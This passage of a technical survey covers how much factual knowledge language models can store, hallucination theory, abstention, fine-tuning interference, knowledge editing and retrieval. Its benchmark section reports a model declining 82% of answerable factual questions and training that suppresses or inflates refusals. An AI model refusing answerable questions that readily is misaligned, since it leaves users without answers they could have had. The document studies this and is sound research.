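At the scale of today's largest training runs, the increase in the last row would be very expensive. If a company has already used the 5 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for Grok 4, gaining another 16 points would take 5 × 10²⁸. The company might reasonably decide to stop, even if its model still lacked most of the domain's facts. This is probably the strongest support for step 3 of the argument, because it explains why no developer would pay for complete coverage by making models larger.

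However, these figures apply to ordinary training, which seldom repeats rare facts. A developer who knows which domain matters can repeat its facts deliberately, as Lin and colleagues did for WikiExpert. A logarithmic law for general-purpose models therefore doesn't determine how much training or capacity a model needs to cover Wikipedia. The law is a better guide to domains where the developer can't list the facts in advance or has no text that contains them.

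### An encyclopaedia written from memory

These tests contain only questions that somebody thought to ask. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) let the models choose the subjects. They asked a model to write an encyclopaedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush without looking anything up, then to write articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way. Llama 3.3 and a version of DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each, and smaller sets on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

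The researchers had another model extract up to ten factual claims from each article in a sample. The model then compared the claims with the Wikipedia article on the same subject or, if Wikipedia had none, with pages from 133 selected websites. For a random sample of subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, contradicted 1.2% and was insufficient to judge 30.5%.

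*LLMPEDIA* (2026), Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper about the project's website, reports that the evidence supported 94% of the claims one link away from the starting article, Vannevar Bush, and 56% six links away. The share it contradicted stayed at 2% or less. For subjects that were absent from Wikipedia but had usable evidence elsewhere, that evidence supported 57.6% of the claims.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's main failure is "silence, not error", but the evidence doesn't establish this. As they acknowledge, the 30.5% of claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts may be correct facts from the long tail, plausible inventions or both. If a model invents a detail about a little-known person, Wikipedia is more likely to omit the subject than to contradict the claim. So the share of false claims is at least the 1.2% that Wikipedia contradicts, and accuracy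 could be anywhere between 68.4% and about 99%, assuming the model that checked the claims made no mistakes.

The project also measures the accuracy of what a model happens to write, which is different from its coverage of a domain. Wikipedia had articles on about 57% of GPT-5-mini's subjects, or roughly 570,000, which is about 8% of the English edition's articles. But the researchers stopped the run while subjects were still in the queue, so the model could have written more. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three models' encyclopaedias, even though the models had started from the same article. A subject's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model has memorised nothing about it.

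### How current models score

Closed-book scores have risen quickly over the past year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult questions in fields including business, health, law and software engineering. At the time, the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. GPT-5.5 later took the lead in accuracy with 57%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. The best score had reached 67% by the time Artificial Analysis replaced the original set of questions.

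The October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its low rate of wrong answers imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, even though it recalled more facts.

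How willing a model is to guess also affects its accuracy. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a 1,000-question test that Google adapted from SimpleQA. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that they should give their best guess and that wrong answers carried no penalty. The average share of refusals then fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested. Comparisons of coverage between models need this kind of adjustment, because a model that declines to answer may still have stored the fact.

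None of these scores measures the share of a domain's facts, or of users' questions, that a model gets right. SimpleQA contains only hard questions, and Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy. A model that scores 68% may answer nearly everything an ordinary user asks about these fields and still lack most of the facts in specialist databases that the test never samples.

### Facts that change after training

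However large its training budget, a model can't be trained on events that happen after its training ends. Badhe and colleagues call facts about such events the "New Tail", and report that models often answer questions about them with outdated information.

New facts are a small share of a domain. At its recent rate of growth, English Wikipedia gains roughly 100,000 articles in six months, or 1.4% of its total. But new facts can account for a much larger share of questions, because people ask about elections, deaths and match results when they are news. In the 1/rank example, about 15% of all questions are about the ten most popular facts. If all ten changed after training, a model that had memorised the other 99,999,990 would still get those questions wrong.

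So a model with fixed parameters can't completely cover an open domain, and training it more often only shortens the delay before it learns new facts. This limit doesn't apply to a fixed snapshot, or to the goal of covering every fact recorded by a given date.

### Facts nobody has written down

Models also can't memorise what was never in their training text. Badhe and colleagues mention skills and working practices that people seldom document, such as how experts reach a diagnosis or how old crafts worked. They also mention communities whose historical records were digitised late or unevenly.

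A model can miss facts recorded only on paper, such as the entries in a town archive's register, and facts nobody has recorded, such as a master weaver's unspoken habit. The register's entries count as gaps even if the domain includes only recorded facts. Someone could scan the register and add it to the training text, but no estimate of training compute includes that work. The weaver's habit counts as a gap only if we define the domain by its subject, such as everything there is to know about weaving, as people often do with open domains. Someone would have to observe the habit and write it down before a model could be trained on it.

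Neither problem affects a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia, which contains only what its editors have written. A model could cover the whole snapshot and still give a thin account of weaving, because Wikipedia's own account is thin.

### Facts on which sources disagree

Some questions have more than one recorded answer. One website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, turned 1,094 such disagreements into closed-book questions to see whether models could recall both answers.

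The researchers looked for disagreements among web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. They kept a question only if human reviewers approved it and authoritative sources elsewhere, such as Wikipedia, supported each answer. Of the 32 models tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did best. It gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, gave only one to 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both answers about 5% of the time on average.

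Models were more likely to give both answers when more web pages supported the less common one. This fits the other evidence on repetition, since a rare account of a well-known event is itself a rare fact. However, the best models' low failure rate doesn't show that they reliably know rare facts. Pan and colleagues required good sources for both answers, which would have excluded many facts that appear on only one or two pages.

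The scoring also counts every omission as a failure of memory. A model that has stored both of Mother Teresa's birth dates might give only the better-supported one, and many users would prefer that. Pan and colleagues can measure how often a model mentions both accounts, but not how often it has stored both.

With a larger budget, a model can learn that one source gives 26 August and another gives 27 August, but both dates can't be true. Repeating one of them more often only makes the model more likely to give it. Such disagreements therefore undermine the goal of answering correctly about every recorded fact. The same applies to an open domain, where new sources can also reopen questions that seemed settled. In a fixed snapshot, the correct answer is whatever the snapshot contains, so the problem arises only where it contains rival values. Wikidata deliberately stores rival values side by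 side, with a rank for each, and a model could in principle memorise the ranks too.

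## Why facts that were not stored produce false answers

A model that lacks a fact often makes up an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Whether memorising more facts would prevent false answers depends on what causes them. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute them to facts missing from the training text and to tests that reward guessing. A later theory, in which the cause is limited memory, predicts false answers even when the training text contains every fact in the domain.

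### Estimating the facts a model has never seen

Suppose a model's training text states people's birthdays a billion times in total. Einstein's appears many times, but 200 million of the statements are about people whose birthday is stated only once. Kalai and colleagues call such a fact a singleton. In this example, singletons make up 20% of the statements.

That percentage also estimates how often a new question will concern a birthday that the text doesn't contain. If we remove one statement from the text at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, so the remaining text no longer gives the birthday. If people ask about each birthday in proportion to how often texts mention it, a new question likewise has about a 20% chance of concerning a birthday the model has never seen. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*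 (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied it to language models.

The model could still avoid errors on these questions by saying it doesn't know, but pre-training discourages that. Text that mentions someone's birthday usually gives the date, and training adjusts the model until it gives dates about as often as the text does. A model whose probabilities match real frequencies is calibrated, like a weather forecaster whose "30% chance of rain" comes true on about 30% of days. Asked about someone who never appeared in training, a calibrated model usually gives a date anyway, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

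Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Each person has 364 wrong dates, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With a billion examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so if 20% of the examples are singletons, a calibrated model gets at least 19% of birthday questions wrong. The paper also describes a training method that would keep the errors to about 20%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. With only 100,000 examples, the third term alone is 33 percentage points, which is more than the 20% singleton rate, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

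The 2023 version covered only models that generate statements without a question, and it had no way to represent "I don't know". Its simplest form also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which makes this form almost useless for them. It works better for facts with a huge number of false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

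The theorem uses singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training text, only to estimate how much is missing, so a model that remembered every singleton perfectly would be subject to the same bound. Memorising the same text more thoroughly therefore doesn't help. Duplicating the text would leave no singletons, but it would add no birthdays and would break the theorem's assumption that the examples are independent. Adding new text helps, though perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few facts are very common and most are rare, singletons often remain a constant share of the text as it grows.

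### What the bound assumes

The theorem covers arbitrary facts whose possible values are all equally likely. It assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions follow the same pattern as the training examples. If either assumption fails, the model will probably make more errors. It may make fewer when it can partly guess a fact, such as a birthplace from a surname.

Kalai and Vempala's theory also has an unusual definition of a "fact", which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This definition suits a fixed snapshot, but not a domain that includes facts nobody has written down.

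The calibration term δ matters most in practice. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated to text that usually gives a date, so δ is large and the theorem's lower bound on errors falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pre-trained. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after the further training that turned it into an assistant. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to make things up, and Kalai and colleagues need another explanation for why chatbots still do.

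### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. However unsure the model is, abstaining never scores better on average than guessing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to favour those that make models guess.

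"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A wrong answer therefore loses one point at t = 0.5, which is the rule Artificial Analysis uses for its net score, and nine points at t = 0.9. A model that is 80% sure should answer at t = 0.5, where it gains 0.6 points on average, but not at t = 0.9, where it loses one point on average.

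The paper's argument about incentives shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but it does not show how much of today's guessing results from that scoring or how much models would change if the tests changed.

### Telling true statements from false ones as a storage problem

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a setting without the cause that Kalai and Vempala identified. The list of facts is finite, the model has seen all of it, and every other statement counts as false. The model receives a plausible statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the statement is on the list. It could do this perfectly with enough memory, and Guo and Li examine what happens when it has less.

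Let P(x) be the share of facts that receive the score x, and Q(x) the share of false statements that receive it. Guo and Li prove that, when false statements vastly outnumber facts, the model has to store at least

P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), added up over all the scores x

bits for each fact. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. If facts and false statements receive the same scores, the sum is zero and the model needs no memory. The better the scores separate the two, the more it needs. The bound applies to any design of model, and Guo and Li show that it can't be improved.

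The simplest case is a model that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share e of false statements. All the facts and a share e of the false statements then receive the score 1, and the sum is log₂(1/e). A counting argument gives the same result. If each statement is accepted at random with probability e, the chance of accepting all n facts is eⁿ, so it takes about 1/eⁿ random sets to find one that contains them all. Recording which set that is takes n × log₂(1/e) bits, or log₂(1/e) bits per fact.

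| False statements accepted | Bits per fact | Parameters for 1.65 billion Wikidata statements | Wrong birthdays accepted per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.7 billion | 36 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.5 billion | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.2 billion | 0.36 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 11 billion | 0.04 |

The parameter counts assume 2 bits per parameter. Each extra bit per fact halves the share of false statements that the model accepts. Even 1% is a poor result, as the last column shows. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so a model that accepts 1% of them accepts three or four wrong dates per person along with the right one.

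The memory required rises without limit as e approaches zero, and Guo and Li conclude that no model with limited memory can avoid hallucination entirely without rejecting everything. This is strictly true only if there are infinitely many possible false statements. For any finite set of statements, a model needs only a finite number of bits to store exactly which ones are true and reject the rest.

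### Why the errors are confident

Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, giving doubtful statements a middling score is not the best strategy under log-loss, the standard measure of error in training. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict, so it is close to zero for a confident, correct verdict and very large for a confident, wrong one.

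Suppose the model has 6.6 bits for each fact and trains on equal numbers of true and false statements. It can rule out 99% of the false ones, but it can't distinguish the remaining 1% from facts. For every 100 facts in training, there is one false statement that the model can't rule out. It has to give all 101 statements the same score, and the score that minimises the loss is 100/101, or about 99%. The model therefore gives 99% confidence to every fact and to 1% of false statements.

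That score is accurate for the training mixture, but false statements are far more common outside it. With birthdays, the unresolved group contains 3.6 wrong dates for every right one. The model could use some of its memory to separate likelier statements in the group from less likely ones, but using that memory to rule out more statements completely reduces the loss more. A confidence threshold can't remove the accepted falsehoods without also removing the facts, because both have exactly the same score.

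To test this, Guo and Li used 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts and trained very small transformers to distinguish them from other random strings. The models had about 0.6, 1 or 2.2 parameters per fact. Each training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of new false strings, and training lasted 30,000 epochs. As predicted, some of the false strings scored as high as the facts. Separating true from false with these scores took only about 12% more bits than the theoretical minimum for the models' error rates. When the researchers gave more weight to recognising facts, the models accepted many more false strings.

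The match was not exact, because the scores of both facts and false strings spread out instead of gathering at two points when facts had little weight in training. The models also scored strings rather than generating text, and they had extremely little memory. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the model with one parameter per fact could not have accepted every fact without also accepting about a quarter of the false strings.

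By the earlier capacity estimates, a 70-billion-parameter model has far more room than this, with about 85 bits for every statement in Wikidata. Guo and Li argue that much less memory is left for arbitrary facts than the parameter count suggests, because training discourages pure memorisation and the model learns grammar and other regular patterns first. They base this on theory and other researchers' results, and don't measure it in a commercial model. But the theorem concerns the information a model has actually stored, and a model with plenty of room can still store little if facts are repeated too rarely in training. In the worst of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk text, models stored only 0.05 bits per parameter. At that rate, the same 70-billion-parameter model would have about 2 bits per Wikidata statement, and to recognise every true statement it would have to accept nearly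 a quarter of the false ones.

### Saying "I don't know"

Abstention prevents false answers without adding facts to the model. It is a general way of answering, so step 4 of the argument doesn't limit it to a list of facts. However, the model also withholds some correct answers.

A developer can train a model to abstain, or leave the model unchanged and use separate software to withhold answers below a chosen level of confidence. The two methods are hard to compare when they result in different shares of questions being answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives false answers to 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but correct answers to only about 5%,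 against 72%. The second might do as well as the first if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

They therefore compared methods at equal answer rates, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. One method, TruthRL, trains a model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On average, of the questions the trained model declined, the original model had answered 84% wrongly and 16% correctly. At that rate, a model that declined 27 questions in 100 would lose about four correct answers.

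Sampling several answers from the original model and checking whether they agreed in meaning did equally well, at 85%. TruthRL still gave fewer wrong answers, but only because the training had improved the answers themselves. So these models already contained much of the information needed to tell good answers from bad ones, and training them to abstain added little. Zhang and colleagues trained models purely for accuracy, then used a classifier on the models' internal states to decide which answers to withhold. Their error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's.

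Another advantage of software is that a developer can adjust how cautious it is. TruthRL's answer rate hardly moved when the researchers retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that changing the reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

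The evidence is also mixed on whether trained abstention carries over to new subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to refuse unanswerable questions and explain what was wrong with them. It also abstained more reliably on subjects outside its training, including Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that rarely appears in training text. On questions about world knowledge, however, it gave slightly fewer correct answers and refused modestly more answerable questions. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models trained to abstain on questions about time-sensitive facts generalised poorly to other domains.

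Some apparent successes may only reflect a greater tendency to refuse any question. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning a model on material it already knew. The version that refused ordinary factual questions most often was also the best at refusing questions with false premises or invented concepts. Recognising an invented concept is also a different task from recognising that one doesn't know a real mayor's birthday. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), fine-tuning for abstention can leave a model either too cautious or still making things up.

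Other training can make models less likely to abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites consistent findings that making models more helpful suppresses refusals, even on unanswerable questions. It also cites a result from the AbstentionBench test that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. But reasoning helps models recall stored facts, so the same training may lead to both more true answers and more false ones.

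### What a model has to store in order to abstain

Guo and Li's theorem also limits abstention, because a model needs memory for information about which facts it has learned in order to decline the right questions. Storing a birthday takes 8.5 bits, enough to pick one date out of 365. If the model should also decline 99% of questions about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, it needs another 6.6 bits for each person whose birthday it has learned. For Wikidata, the same requirement would add about 5.5 billion parameters to the 11 billion needed for the facts.

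A real model probably needs less memory, because the theorem assumes that stored and missing facts follow no pattern. A model could learn the general rule that it seldom stores the birthdays of small-town mayors, and apply that rule to thousands of mayors using almost no memory. It would then withhold correct answers about the few mayors whose birthdays it had stored.

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn the extent of their knowledge if they are large enough. Prato and colleagues fine-tuned models on the diaries of invented people, each with one to eight entries, and then asked for all of one person's entries. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models increasingly produced the right number when trained on enough diaries. The smallest model,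 with 7 million parameters, improved as the number of diarists rose to 4,000 and then got worse. Prato and colleagues attribute this decline to the model running out of capacity.

When memory is fixed, a model can give fewer false answers only by also giving fewer true ones. Under Guo and Li's formula, a model with 6.6 bits per fact can limit the share of false statements it accepts to 1% if it accepts every fact, about 0.4% if it rejects one fact in ten, and 0.0025% if it rejects half. No confidence threshold or later check on the model's scores can improve on these rates without information from outside the model.

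### Where the two theories disagree

The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers errors about facts that the model never saw, and its bound would hold even with unlimited memory. The errors in Guo and Li's theorem arise even when the model has seen every fact, but would disappear if memory were unlimited.

The two theories disagree about how easily a model could stop making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that a system could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else, and they conclude that the main obstacle is grading. In Guo and Li's theory, that works only if the system can store the whole database. If it can't, a change in grading can make the model abstain more often, but it will also abstain on more of the facts it has learned.

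They also make different predictions about facts that appear many times in training. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong, although they mention limited capacity as a possible separate cause. Guo and Li expect errors wherever the model has stored too little information. In the Google DeepMind experiments on Knowledge Graph facts, even the largest model got some of its training facts wrong after many epochs, which Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't explain.

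Memorising more therefore prevents false answers better in some domains than in others. If a developer trains a model on all of a fixed snapshot and users ask only about that snapshot, the model has seen every fact it needs, and each additional bit stored per fact can halve the share of false statements it accepts. In an open domain, the model can avoid false answers about facts newer than its training text only by abstaining or getting the information elsewhere.

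## Correcting and updating facts after training

A developer whose model gives wrong or outdated answers can also correct it after training. Suppose Andoria, the invented country from Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments, moves its capital from Copperton to Tinbury. The developer could fine-tune the model on sentences about the new capital, calculate a direct change to the parameters that produce the old answer, or leave the parameters alone and give the model a store of facts to consult. Any of these methods can work for one fact, but the number of corrections at which problems start differs greatly between them.

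### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers routinely fine-tune models, so fine-tuning would be a convenient way to add facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on Google's PaLM 2-S. They had the model answer questions based on Wikidata facts, such as who founded an organisation, 170 times each. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested the copies on other questions.

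The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a copy had learned to answer most of the known questions but few of the unknown ones. It then fell as the copy learned the rest. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the fraction of the training set that is known facts the model answers correctly, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them lowers the score by about four points. The worst case was a copy trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone. It scored 55.8% on facts the original model had reliably known, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at the peak.

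Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data avoids most of this damage. Both methods suit a developer who is teaching a model how to answer, but not one who wants it to learn those facts.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, saw the same conflict in small models trained from scratch on invented biographies. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. The model was slow to start learning partly because it already made confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen, and training had to undo these first.

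The attention layers changed very little during the collapse, and a simple feed-forward network with no attention reproduced the main effects. Zucchet and colleagues therefore think new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers. Mixing the old biographies into the fine-tuning text restored some of the lost knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

### Which old facts a model loses

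Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before. To isolate the effect of the unknown facts, they ran a control without them. They also tried training only some of the layers.

| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
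|---|---|---|
| Known facts only (control) | none to learn | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

When fine-tuning included the new facts, accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable in the control, which left the new facts out, so they caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

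Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on all the facts, with a penalty when its next-token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Methods that limited changes to the parameters instead of the predictions worked much less well.

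To find out why old facts disappear, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 points after it learned a million with codes. In a separate comparison with 10,000 places, the model forgot more when its internal states for the new names were closer to those for real cities.

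The explanation is that a model finds a fact through its internal representation of the subject, which we can call a key. Training the model to answer "Greece" for Bergadena also makes "Greece" more likely for any subject with a similar key, such as Milan. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified theory, the chance of losing an old fact rises as this ratio falls:

m ÷ (η × √(S/d))

Here m is the model's original margin in favour of the right answer, η is the learning rate, d is the length of the key, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and each new fact's key. If there are a hundred times as many new facts with the same average overlap, S is a hundred times as large and the ratio is a tenth as large. The theory predicts which facts the model is more likely to lose, but not how many.

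Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference, not a shortage of capacity, drives the forgetting. That is convincing for their experiment, which came nowhere near the capacity limit. Choosing one of about 195 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits, or 0.3% of what 1.5 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Most real corrections concern people and places with ordinary names, so the 39-point loss is a better measure of the risk than the result for codes. The self-distillation results come from runs with around 10,000 new facts, a hundredth of the million in the capacity estimate.

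Continued pre-training on ordinary text can also make a model worse at questions it used to answer correctly. In *Mixture-of-Memories*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model further on Wikipedia. Its score on WebQuestions rose from 29.3 to 34.1, but its score on Natural Questions fell from 20.6 to 12.2. Some of the fall may reflect a change in how the model words its answers, since the scoring depends on matching the expected words.

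### Rewriting one association

Editing methods avoid repeated training by calculating the change to the parameters directly. The best-known early method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It would change Andoria's capital in the model roughly as follows.

1. *Locate the fact.* The researchers scramble the model's internal representation of "Andoria" so that it no longer answers "Copperton". They then restore the original internal states one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back. For facts like this, the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model matter most, at the last token of the subject's name.
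2. *Find the key.* In one of those layers, a matrix W turns an incoming list of numbers, k, into an outgoing list, Wk. The researchers record k at the end of "Andoria" in several different texts and take the average.
3. *Find the new value.* They search for an outgoing list, v, that makes the model answer "Tinbury" when it replaces Wk.
4. *Change the matrix.* They replace W with a new matrix that turns k into v and disturbs the output for other keys as little as possible.

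The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys that occur in a large sample of ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, as intended. For another subject with key j, the output moves by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹j ÷ kᵀC⁻¹k. If that fraction is 0.1, the other subject receives a tenth of Andoria's change. Editing therefore has the same basic weakness as fine-tuning, because subjects with similar keys interfere with one another.

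The formula also suggests why an edit may not spread to related facts. A question such as "Which country's capital is Tinbury?" gives the model the key for Tinbury, and the edit hardly changes what the model retrieves with that key. To correctly name the animal that Andoria's capital is famous for, the model must first recall that the capital is Tinbury and then recall Tinbury's animal.

MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, calculates thousands of edits together and spreads the change across several layers. AlphaEdit, published in 2025, restricts each change to directions that leave the outputs for a sample of existing keys unchanged, but the number of these directions is limited. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each key in a feed-forward layer has 14,336 numbers, so a single matrix can map at most 14,336 independent keys to exact values, including the keys for old facts that must be preserved.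 Beyond that limit, edits have to be approximate. Approximate edits can still work, since the right answer only has to score higher than the alternatives.

### From one edit to two million

An editing method that scales has to change the chosen answers, apply the change to other wordings and related questions, and leave everything else unchanged. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tests all of this with more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs based on real changes to Wikidata, compared with around 20,000 in earlier test sets that used Wikidata. Half a million is still only about as many edits as Wikipedia receives in a day.

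The largest claim is in *UltraEdit* (2025), which describes a method that adapts its calculations as successive edits alter the model. The paper reports that performance stayed stable over as many as 2 million edits, and that the method was more than seven times as fast as earlier ones and used less than a quarter of the memory. However, according to its limitations section, the researchers did not evaluate edited models at larger scales, such as after 2 million edits, because of the cost of using another language model as a judge. The claim of stability therefore rests on narrower tests and is weak evidence that a model would still be a good general assistant after 2 million edits.

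A rough capacity calculation doesn't rule out 2 million edits. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one feed-forward matrix of the kind ROME changes has about 59 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter and 13.3 bits per fact, it could hold almost 9 million facts. But the matrix already stores what the model learned in training, and a particular editing method may not be able to use any spare capacity without damaging that.

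### Retrieval from documents

The third option is to leave the old fact in the parameters and supply the new one when someone asks. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds passages related to the question and places them before it in the prompt, so the model can draw on them when it answers. The developer corrects a fact by editing the documents, and the correction takes effect as soon as the search index includes it. The number of facts available to the model no longer depends on its number of parameters.

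The model still has to use the passages well. Lu, Wei and colleagues gave two models the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each question. Retrieval raised Mistral's average score over five question sets from 32.1 to 33.4, but lowered the average of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 33.2 to 30.3. On Natural Questions, Llama's score fell from 27.0 to 20.2.

The same paper proposes a more selective store for corrections. Each entry contains a question and its answer. When a user asks a question, the system finds the closest stored question and uses a small classifier to estimate how likely the stored answer is to be correct. If the estimate is high enough, the model copies the stored answer. Otherwise it answers without using the store.

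For each of two models, the researchers wrote 200 corrections into an empty store. The share of the corresponding questions that the models answered correctly rose from 0.5% to 99.5% for Mistral and 100% for Llama. Only one of 400 previously correct answers to other questions changed. The Llama system had correctly given 2017 as the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name*, but now answered "May 11, 2018". The researchers tested the corrections with exactly the wording they had stored, so the near-perfect scores show that the system can retrieve its entries, but not whether it can recognise a rephrased question.

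### Training a model to look facts up

A model with retrieval still has old facts in its parameters and may rely on them when the search fails. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to keep facts out of the parameters from the start. They had a language model mark the facts in a 3-billion-token Wikipedia collection and insert a database lookup before each one. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the training text contains a lookup for (Napoleon, Birth Date), then the value it returns, then the date as it appeared in the article.

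The error calculation during pre-training excludes the database's replies, so the model learns to write requests and continue from the replies but is not trained to predict the replies themselves. When someone uses the finished model, software searches a database of 54.6 million triples for each request and inserts the closest match.

The 382-million-parameter model scored 50.8% on questions about little-known subjects, compared with 22.7% for a standard model of the same size and 29.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Reference sources supported 31.9% of the claims in biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0% for the standard model and 34.0% for Llama 2.

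Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion by removing the entries for 5% of a set of facts about 200 invented authors. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's answers about those facts from the answers of a model that had never had them, and the first model's other abilities did not suffer. A leading method that removes facts by further training did damage those abilities. A developer could correct a fact just as directly by changing its entry.

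*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to write facts as triples. When the model is about to state a fact, it produces a special token, and the software searches a store using the model's internal state at that token instead of a query in words. Each entry in the store pairs a similar internal state with a short piece of text. The researchers built one store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia and another of 2.2 billion from Wikipedia and educational web pages.

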